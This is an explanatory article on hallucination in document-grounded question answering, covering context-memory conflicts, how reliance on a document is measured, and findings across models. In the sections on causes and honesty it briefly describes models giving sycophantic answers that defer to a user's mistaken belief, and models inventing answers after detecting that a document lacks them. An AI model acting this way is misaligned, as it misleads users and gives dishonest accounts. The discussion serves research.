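# Hallucination in contextual question answering: context reliance, comprehension and honesty

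## What counts as hallucination when the model has been given a document?

In contextual question answering, a language model receives a question and a text, and has to answer from the text. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. The text supplied with the question is called the provided context, or "the document" for short, and may be a contract the user pasted in or a few passages fetched by a search engine. Models sometimes answer wrongly even when the answer is in the document, and the wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, but they disagree on exactly which errors count.

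Many systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever fetched the passages that best matched a question, and a generator wrote an answer from the question and those passages. The system could therefore draw on both the collection of passages and its parametric memory, which is what the model can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An engineer can inspect the passages, and can replace them when the facts change, without retraining the model.

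A closed-book answer comes from parametric memory alone, with no document. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the best version of the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison. The RAG system could also use its parametric memory. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, it still got 11.8% of the questions right, whether through recall or through clues in the passages. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, but it is a risk for someone who wants to know what a particular contract contains, because the model can answer without using the contract.

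### Faithful and factual

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a model is given this document: "Spain beat Argentina 1–0 after extra time in the final of the 2026 men's World Cup. Ferran Torres scored in the 106th minute." The result is real, and PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026) carries the Associated Press account of the match, played on 19 July. Suppose also that the model finished training before that date, so its parametric memory has Argentina, the 2022 winners, as champions. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the same two facts as an example of a context-memory conflict, in which the document and parametric memory give different answers. A user asks the model who the men's world champions are.

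An answer is faithful if the document supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. The answer "Spain" is both. The other cells of the table use a hypothetical misprinted version of the document that gives the score as 2–0, and a question about who set up the goal. The document does not name that player, who was Nico Williams according to The Brussels Times' *Spain dethrone Argentina and win World Cup for the second time* (2026).

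| | True of the world (factual) | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the document (faithful) | "Spain are the champions." | "The score was 2–0", from the misprinted document |
| Not supported by the document (unfaithful) | "Nico Williams set up the goal." | "Argentina are the champions." |

The Nico Williams cell is hard to classify because the claim is true but the document does not support it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary that the source document does not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document ("Argentina beat Spain"), from extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. They called true additions like the Nico Williams one factual hallucinations.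 They thought these acceptable if they improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

That argument depends a good deal on how often the additions are true. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark summaries of 500 BBC articles, some by journalists and some by four automatic systems. Hallucinations appeared in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems had learned from journalists' opening sentences, which often contained facts missing from the rest of the article, so their training had in effect rewarded additions.

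Recent models show much lower rates when they have the right document, though the tasks and marking differ too much for a direct comparison. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gave several models the correct reference text and used other language models to mark 2,989 answers for each combination of model and prompt. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters contradicted the text or added unsupported claims in 0.97% to 3.71% of answers, depending on the prompt. Among the small models that run on a phone-sized device, Gemma 4 was about as faithful as Qwen, while Gemma 3n hallucinated roughly twice as often as Gemma 4 under every prompt.

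The number of terms has meanwhile grown. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types, and classes "context fabrication", content that goes beyond the supplied material, as a faithfulness hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between such schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out their categories.

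Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the disagreement to choices that most studies leave unstated. Their opening example is a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization would probably call that a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage, and one who works on general knowledge questions would not. To settle the matter, an evaluator has to specify:

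- a reference world $W$, the source that fixes what is true;
- a view, the part of that world which the model can see;
- a conflict policy $P$, the rule for which source wins when sources disagree.

Each claim $c$ in the answer to an input $x$ then has a value $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ of true, false or unknown, and the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. If the match report is the reference world and the policy is that the document overrides parametric memory, "Argentina" is a hallucination.

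If a model names some Spanish midfielder as the player who set up the goal, the match report neither confirms nor rules out the claim, so its value is "unknown" and the formal definition does not count it as a hallucination. The definition of Maynez and colleagues does, and it is more useful for answering from a document because a user who asks what a document contains is misled by any confident detail that is not in it. Hallucination in this setting therefore means a fluent answer that the provided context does not support.

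### One wrong answer, several causes

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial RAG products, found that most wrong answers came with retrieved evidence attached. This shows only that the search returned something, which may not have been enough to answer the question. But in a third of the failures in a pilot run of one vendor's system, the retrieved text contained the correct answer, and the system either declined to answer or answered wrongly. These failures occurred after retrieval, so better search would not have prevented them.

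Suppose the model has the match report and still answers "Argentina". It may have answered from parametric memory, because its training data contained years of text in which Argentina were champions and that association outweighed the document. Or it may have used the document but mistaken the loser for the winner in a sentence that names both teams. This second error doesn't require parametric memory, so it could also happen with two village teams that never appeared in the training data.

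The user can also cause a wrong answer. If the prompt ends with "I'm quite sure it's Argentina," the model may output Argentina even after working out that the answer is Spain. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want.

The answer is the same in each case, but the fixes differ. Newer training data would add Spain to the model's parametric memory but wouldn't help if the model confuses winners with losers. A model that reads correctly and then defers wouldn't benefit from better reading comprehension.

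The causes can also combine. The user's remark is part of the prompt, so the prompt contains two statements that disagree. Fouilhé and colleagues, following an earlier survey, call a contradiction between pieces of context an inter-context conflict, and distinguish it from a conflict between the context and the model's parametric memory. A model that gives the user's remark too much weight as evidence has misjudged its sources, but it is harder to say whether it has also been dishonest.

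Liu and colleagues would not count some of these cases as hallucination. They reserve the term for a wrong internal picture of the world. If a model has registered its own uncertainty but answers confidently because of its training or its prompt, they call that an incentive error. Their formal test cannot distinguish the two, because it examines only the claims in the output, and "Argentina" is the same claim whatever produced it.

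Now suppose the user asks who set up the goal. The document does not name the player, and a model trained before the match cannot recall the name. A good response is abstention, which means declining to answer or pointing out that the document does not contain the answer. A model that gives a specific name instead has fabricated an answer. It may have failed to detect that the name is missing, or detected this and produced a name anyway. If the guess happens to be Nico Williams, the answer is factual, but the process that produced it is no better than if the name had been wrong.

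*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes temporal facts, which change over time, from static and disputable ones. The identity of the world champions is a temporal fact. Augenstein's group found that conflicts between document and memory are rare in text that search systems actually retrieve, and that artificial test sets overstate their effect. The World Cup case is therefore useful for separating causes but a poor guide to how common each of them is.

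### Context reliance, context comprehension and honesty

The three routes to "Argentina" correspond to three conditions a good answer might have to meet. Context reliance is the degree to which the answer depends on the document rather than on parametric memory. Context comprehension is finding the relevant parts of the document, combining them and drawing the right inferences. Honesty is giving the answer that the model's internal evidence supports.

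Bakman, Kang and colleagues at the University of Southern California, Capital One and the University of California, Irvine proposed the triad of context reliance, comprehension and honesty in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025). They hypothesized that models are most likely to fall short of an ideal model in these three areas, and used the triad to predict which answers would be wrong.

They describe honesty as "avoiding intentional lies". Intention is difficult to establish in a language model, but the definition in terms of internal evidence requires only a mismatch between what the model has computed and what it outputs, which an experimenter can at least look for.

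None of the conditions is the same as being correct. A model whose training data ran past July 2026 could ignore the document and answer "Spain" from memory, which would be correct but involve no context reliance. A model that misreads the report and answers according to its misreading is honest but wrong. With the misprinted report, a model could meet all three conditions and give a false score. A model can also be dishonest and correct, if it misreads the report, concludes "Argentina", and then switches to "Spain" because the user insists.

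Fabrication is harder to classify under this scheme. If a model names a midfielder the document doesn't mention, it may have failed at reliance (it drew on something other than the document), comprehension (it did not detect that the name was missing) or honesty (it detected the gap and answered anyway). The scheme has no separate condition for knowing when to abstain, so an invented answer has to be classified as some combination of these three failures.

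### Inside the model

Telling these faults apart often requires looking at how the model computes its answer. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Bakman and colleagues write this probability as $P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c, \theta)$, where $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, $x$ the question with its instructions, $c$ the document and $\theta$ the model's weights. After "The world champions are", the model might give "Spain" a probability of 0.6 and "Argentina" 0.3.

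The model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The hidden state after the last layer determines the next-token probabilities.

Most layers contain attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head moves information from one token to another. For example, while the model is writing its answer, a head can bring in information from the word "Spain" in the document. A feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, processes each token's hidden state separately. A common view is that these blocks store most facts, though experiments by Augenstein's group count against it.

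A direction is a vector $v$ in the same space as the hidden states. Researchers use its dot product with a hidden state $h$, $h \cdot v = \sum_i h_i v_i$, to estimate how strongly some property is present, such as how much the model is drawing on the document. This assumes that models encode such properties roughly linearly.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test this more directly by steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model runs, often by adding a multiple of a direction ($h' = h + \alpha v$), and checking whether the answers change.

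Many detection methods give each answer a risk score, and a standard measure of how well such a score works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher risk score than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

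## How can one tell whether an answer came from the document or from memory?

If a document says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and a model answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital, the model may have copied the name from the document or recalled it from training. The answer alone doesn't show which. Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help, because a model that knew all the facts and ignored every document would score as well as one that read them.

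Researchers therefore make the document and parametric memory disagree. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a document and record the closed-book answer.
2. Choose a different answer of the same kind and prepare a document that supports it.
3. Ask again with this document in the prompt.
4. Label the new answer as memory, document or neither.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this with one-sentence documents, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed directly by the question. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. At least 80% of the answers named either the true capital or the one in the document. Models gave the true capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data. Yu and colleagues assumed that the models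 remembered the true capitals and did not check this first.

A common summary of the labels is the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_d},$$

where $f_m$ is the number of memory answers and $f_d$ the number of document answers. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither. If 20 answers out of 100 come from memory, 30 from the document and 50 from neither, $M_R$ is 40%, although only a fifth of the answers came from memory.

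### Two ways to build the conflict

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited existing passages. Their software found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

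The experiments mainly used T5, further trained on question-answering data, and counted only questions that the model answered correctly with the unedited passage. For the version trained on Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The ratio also rose with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it went from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter version to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version.

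The 1.5% figure calls for caution because Longpre and colleagues checked that the model could answer from the original passage, but not that it could answer without one. On unfamiliar questions, the model may have had little relevant memory for the document to override.

Training also affected the ratio. Models trained with less relevant passages gave the memorized answer more often, presumably because those passages had been less useful during training. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

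Substitution can leave evidence for the original answer in the passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage about Washington, D.C., where replacing the city's name with "London" leaves the Washington Monument in the sentence. A model that still answers "Washington" may therefore be using the document rather than its memory.

Xie and colleagues asked each of eight models for a closed-book answer and the background facts supporting it. They then picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage from scratch in its favour. A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its answer. They also showed each model its own background facts and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they discarded the question, because the original memory had not been firm. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about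 people, places and works, 7,947 questions remained for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

The final test was multiple choice, with the model's answer from memory, the passage's conflicting answer and "uncertain" as options. On PopQA, the models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, often stuck with their answer from memory when the passage was made by substitution, but they mostly followed the newly written passages. The models and dataset were the same, so the quality of the conflicting passage explains much of the difference.

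Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that models answered from memory about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the document about 96% of the time in the second. The 47% is hard to reconcile with the original results of Longpre and colleagues, who report ratios from 1.5% to 50% or more, depending on the questions and the size of the model. Their paper does include a figure of 47.5%, but it is the share of invented answers, found nowhere in the passage, among 40 that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute. Jeripity Venkata also refers to seven models, whereas the original experiments used versions of two, T5 and RoBERTa.

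The 96% figure is closer to what its source reports. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages supporting the rival answer and none supporting its own, its memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7%, so it followed the documents in about 96% of the cases where it gave one of the two answers. Across the eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA and from 2.6% to 44.9% on StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning. The two methods do differ, but comparing 47 with 96 makes the difference look more exact than it is.

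Models' high rates of following the document also depended on no other passage contradicting it. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage supporting the model's memory and one supporting a rival answer, ChatGPT chose the memory answer in 43.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.4%. Llama2-7B's memorization ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second. Cutting the rival passage down to a bare statement of its answer reduced ChatGPT's choice of that answer from 56.7% to 18.8% of cases, while cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

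### Measuring how far a document moves the answer

A label treats a near tie and a certainty alike. The model's probabilities give a finer measure, and the simplest one compares the two candidate answers:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{document answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{memory answer} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

A positive gap favours the document's answer, and a negative gap favours the answer from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues labelled answers by the sign of this gap and also checked which answer the model wrote. The two methods agreed closely on the rate of memory answers (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on the rate of document answers (about 0.73). Because the gap compares only two candidates, it misses cases where the model wrote a third answer, which sometimes happened.

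Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed measures that use the probabilities of all possible answers. They objected that a single memorization ratio hides differences between documents and between the people or places in the question, and that it applies only when document and memory conflict. Their persuasion score describes one document $c$ and one question $q$:

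$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

Here $p(a \mid c,q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ with that document, and $p(a \mid q)$ is its average probability over the whole range of documents that might precede the question. The score is zero if the document leaves the average unchanged. The susceptibility score describes the question, and is the average persuasion score over those documents:

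$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q).$$

Both scores are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Susceptibility is zero if documents make no difference. Its maximum is the entropy of the average answer distribution, which measures how uncertain the answer is before one knows which document the model received.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks who the men's world champions are, and the model is equally likely to receive the report of Spain's victory or an old article that calls Argentina champions.

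| | Spain | Argentina | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the match report | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With the old article | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

With the match report, the log-probability gap is $\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.30 \approx 0.69$, so the model favours the document's answer by two to one. The report's persuasion score is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.35} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.55} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.14 \text{ nats}.$$

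The same calculation gives about 0.17 nats for the old article. The question's susceptibility is the mean of the two values, about 0.16 nats out of a possible 0.93. Knowing which document the model received therefore removes about a sixth of the uncertainty about its answer.

Neither of these scores shows which answer a document pushed the model towards. The old article gets a high persuasion score for pushing the model towards the answer it already remembered, and a document that pushed it towards a third team could also score high. The log-probability gap shows the direction, but only between two answers.

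Du and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open models, with questions on 122 kinds of fact. Half of the people and places in the questions were real and half were invented. They estimated the averages from 600 short contexts for each kind of fact, and used only the first token of the answer. For open questions, contexts that got the model to repeat their answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left the model's answer unchanged on 59% of the kinds of fact. For yes-or-no questions the figure was only 34%, so the scores and the labels evidently measure somewhat different things. The scores also showed that questions about well-known subjects were less susceptible in the model they studied most closely, a difference that one overall ratio would hide.

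### Deleting evidence instead of contradicting it

These conflict tests all use documents that contain false statements, and a model may treat a false document differently from a true one. Another approach is to take a true document and delete a piece that the answer requires. If the model still answers correctly, the answer may have come from somewhere other than the document.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this with puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle supplies sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver works out the rules and translates new sentences. The solver should need no outside knowledge of the language. In a puzzle on Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions require that word. Without that example, a solver has no direct evidence for the word.

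Their Question Damage Score counts the questions that depend on an example in this way:

$$D_Q(j) = \left|\left\{q_r : \exists\,\phi_i \in \mathcal{F}_r \text{ with } F_{ij}=1 \text{ and } \sum_{\ell} F_{i\ell}=1\right\}\right|.$$

$\mathcal{F}_r$ is the set of words in question $q_r$ and its correct answer, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ contains word $\phi_i$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is 1 only when exactly one example contains the word. The Pali example has a score of 2. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example with a score above zero.

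Majmudar and Filatova made two versions of each puzzle, one without its highest-scoring example and one without an example chosen at random. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use only the examples provided. With the highest-scoring example deleted, Gemini's average score fell from 0.730 to 0.662, GPT-5.4's from 0.425 to 0.406 and Claude's from 0.313 to 0.293. The drops could not have been large, because most questions in a puzzle did not depend on the deleted example.

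Gemini both solved the puzzles and judged whether each shortened version was still solvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.700 to 0.900 after the deletion. The puzzles date from 2010 to 2025, so Gemini may have seen some of the published answers in training.

The evidence for memory is still indirect. The method flags suspicious answers, but other tests have to establish where they came from. The score counts anything between two spaces as a word, so a solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from parts that appear in other examples. Majmudar and Filatova ran each model once per puzzle, so some of the improvements could be due to chance. An unchanged total also doesn't show that the model answered the damaged question correctly, because it might have got that question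 wrong both times.

### The same test on 31 models

The early studies of conflict between document and memory used few models, and Yu and colleagues tested only one kind of fact with one wording. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five more kinds of fact. The table gives the average rate of memory answers and its rank correlation with model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that every larger model gave more memory answers than every smaller one.

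| Relation | Prompts | Memory answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete and sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book and author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company and headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company and founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Country and official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| All six | | 24% | +0.53 |

Larger models therefore look less faithful to the document, but this is partly because smaller models haven't memorized the facts being tested. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a control that asked for the same facts with no conflicting statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. When a document gave those models a false author, they almost never answered with the true one. This could look like perfect reliance on the document, but the models had no memory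 of the true author to use instead.

Some of the apparent growth in preference for memory with model size probably comes from larger models being able to recall more facts. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, and these two relations have the weakest correlations with size. The strong correlations all come from relations where small models could recall less. Suppose one model can recall 20 facts out of 100 and another can recall 80, and both answer from memory on half of the facts they can recall. They then answer from memory 10% and 40% of the time, even though they treat documents the same way. The closed-book check that Xie and colleagues used avoids this problem by removing facts the model has no answer for.

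An answer can also be labelled "document" when the model has not understood the document. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement so that it denied the false answer, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model still favoured the denied city over the true capital in 97% of cases, about as often as when the statement affirmed it, so it was evidently repeating a nearby name. The largest Pythia model favoured the false answer in 51% of cases when the statement affirmed it and 9% when the statement denied it.

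The effect of post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, differed between the two newer model families. It lowered the rate of answers from memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, the rate rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct version and fell by 5.0 in the Reasoning version. Some individual changes were larger. On questions about book authors, the rate fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 61.6 in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size. These figures may not carry over to ordinary use, because all models received plain text without the chat formatting that assistants normally get and could write only ten tokens.

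The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of this. Fouilhé and colleagues found the largest swing across all 31 models, 95.0 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B. It favoured the memorized capital in 0.0% of cases in the question-and-answer format and in 95.0% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country, although the same false statement came first in both formats. GPT-2 models moved by only 6.6 to 16.4 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, which seems to come from a separate test on Pythia alone.

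Replacing the one-sentence document with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens increased document answers in every model, by a median of 19 points, which supports the findings of Xie and colleagues. In Qwen3-Base-8B, document answers rose from 39% to 97%. But coherence was not the only factor. Fouilhé and colleagues placed an irrelevant paragraph on plant cells between the false statement and the question, which raised document answers from 29% to 93% in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The same kind of paragraph reduced document answers by 38.8 points in one Ministral-3 model.

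Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and document is "not a stable, model-level property", and their results justify this. The effect of a coherent passage is general, but how often a model relies on the document still depends on the fact, the document and the phrasing. Explicit instructions and answers the model has already committed to can change this rate further. A rate measured on one-line statements about capitals is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will treat a contract. To find that out, an evaluator would have to alter facts in real contracts, ask about them in users' own words, and check beforehand what the model answers without the document.

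## When do models follow the document, and when should they?

The models that Longpre and colleagues tested seemed to stick to their own answers, while those that Xie and colleagues tested seemed to follow the document. In a May 2026 preprint, Jeripity Venkata tried to reconcile such results and argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. When the model receives only a document and a question, the quality of the document should matter most. When the model has already given its own answer before seeing the document, the outcome should depend on how well it learned the fact in training. When the prompt names the source to trust, that instruction should outweigh everything else.

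This scheme doesn't settle the original disagreement, because it puts both studies in the lone-document group. The preprint attributes the difference between them to the coherence of the passages, which its experiment did not vary. Xie and colleagues' comparison of edited and newly written passages is better evidence on that point. The new experiment is more informative about earlier answers and instructions.

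### The same false sentence in three situations

Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and sorted them into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and put it in a one-sentence document. One such sentence named the film director John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series made decades after he died. Five models received 9,970 prompts in all. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the false sentence.

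| Model | Lone document | After its own answer, all facts | After its own answer, little-known facts | After its own answer, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
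| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

For the middle columns, the conversation included the model's closed-book answer as its previous turn. The user then said that a new source disagreed, supplied the false sentence and repeated the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 14 points less often than when it saw the sentence alone. In another version, a single message told the model what it had said earlier, and GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model's memory only really competes with the document after the model has given its answer in the conversation. That may be right, but the two prompts also differ in wording, since only the longer conversation included a warning that the sources disagreed.

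When DeepSeek V3's rate of following the document fell to 53.4%, it kept its earlier answer only about a fifth of the time. About a quarter of its replies matched neither the document nor its earlier answer, so the fall alone overstates how often it kept that answer.

Models were less likely to follow the document when the subject was more famous, and the effect was clear in four of the five models. Across all five, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, although the effect in Gemini was weak and disappeared under some ways of counting. Models also tend to be right more often about famous subjects. In the single-message version, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong without a document and on 56.6% of those it had got right. The main analysis did not control for whether the model was right without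 the document, so correct memory may explain some of the effect of fame.

How often a fact changes may also affect whether models follow the document. Augenstein reports that false documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often, and that this predicted resistance better than fame did. Users need the opposite, since a model's memory goes out of date only for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when it measured change by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. But PopQA consists mostly of stable facts, and the count included edits to every part of the entry.

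The instruction test used 100 of the questions. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The share of answers that followed the document was 100% for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3 under the first prompt, and fell to 6.1% and 70.8% under the second. These percentages match the preprint's breakdown by fame only if answers that matched neither source are excluded. Including them, GPT-5.5 gave the document's false answer on 5 of the 100 questions and DeepSeek V3 on 63. Gemini gave it on 6, but about half of Gemini's answers matched neither source, so the instruction did not consistently restore its earlier answers.

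The study has one independent author, and its questions are mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document is a single synthetic sentence. Some citations are garbled. One reference names Augenstein as the author but carries the identifier of the paper by Xie and colleagues. The discussion also reports that GPT-5.5 follows the document on 94.6% of famous facts after giving its own answer, but the figure in the results table is 71.0% for famous facts and 94.6% for little-known ones. The broad effect of instructions is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact figures need replication.

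### When the instruction is not enough

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got a much weaker result from a similar instruction. They began with questions on which real sources disagree. For example, the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai is fishing in one passage and professions such as IT and medicine in another. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then used the passage for the rejected answer as a plausible contradiction. They had GPT-4o write implausible contradictions, following examples in its prompt such as a passage in which the United States Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752.

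The researchers told the models to ignore the passage and choose among four options from their own belief. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. An instruction that almost stopped GPT-5.5 from answering from the document therefore failed on most questions with GPT-5.2 when the contradiction was plausible. The two tests used different materials as well as different models. A belief about a disputed question is probably easier to shift than a belief about who directed a famous film, and a real passage is more persuasive than a sentence with a randomly chosen name.

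The opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, did not work perfectly either. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its belief, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% that Jeripity Venkata found in all five models. Conflict with their beliefs had little effect when the models only had to copy the sentence containing the answer.

Greater reliance on the document isn't always an improvement. Adding an explanation to the plausible passages raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 70.2% to 85.5% when it was supposed to use the passage, but cut its score from 25.7% to 4.1% when it was supposed to use its memory. Stronger wording in the instructions didn't reliably help. It raised Mistral-7B's average from 45.7% to 49.5% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2% to 30.8%. Sun and colleagues say the relative pattern survived these changes of wording,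 but it did not fully survive for Mistral-7B. On passage-only questions in this check, that model did better with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones, the opposite of the main result.

The researchers also gave the models two passages that disagreed and asked for an answer that reflected both, so the right response was to select both answers. With a plausible rival passage, Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly the right pair in 1.3% of cases, yet it scored 60.2 on F1, which gives partial credit. Selecting only one of two right answers earns an F1 of about 67, so a model can score near 60 while almost never reporting the disagreement. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 on the same measure.

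Researchers often use a language model to mark such tests, and a conflict between the document and the judge's own memory can lead it to mark faithful answers wrong. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. One question asked whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the tested model repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the treatments were dangerous, although its task was only to check whether the answer matched the reference.

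### Errors that look right

The effect of plausibility had already appeared in older models. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) collected more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a source text. It then altered the answers in the texts to varying degrees, changing a dose, for example, to anything from a tenth of its real value to ten times as much. The test included both cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong and cases where the reverse was true, so a model could not get a perfect score by ignoring every document, as it could if all the documents were false.

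GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97.1% with the correct article. But when its memory was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the best model in the comparison, did so 31.3% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the test with errors, so these figures don't show how often models are misled in ordinary use.

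The models accepted larger errors in the document less often. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation in adults. The source text gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. When the altered text gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When it gave 300 mg, GPT-4o rejected that figure but returned to its own incorrect answer of 20 mg.

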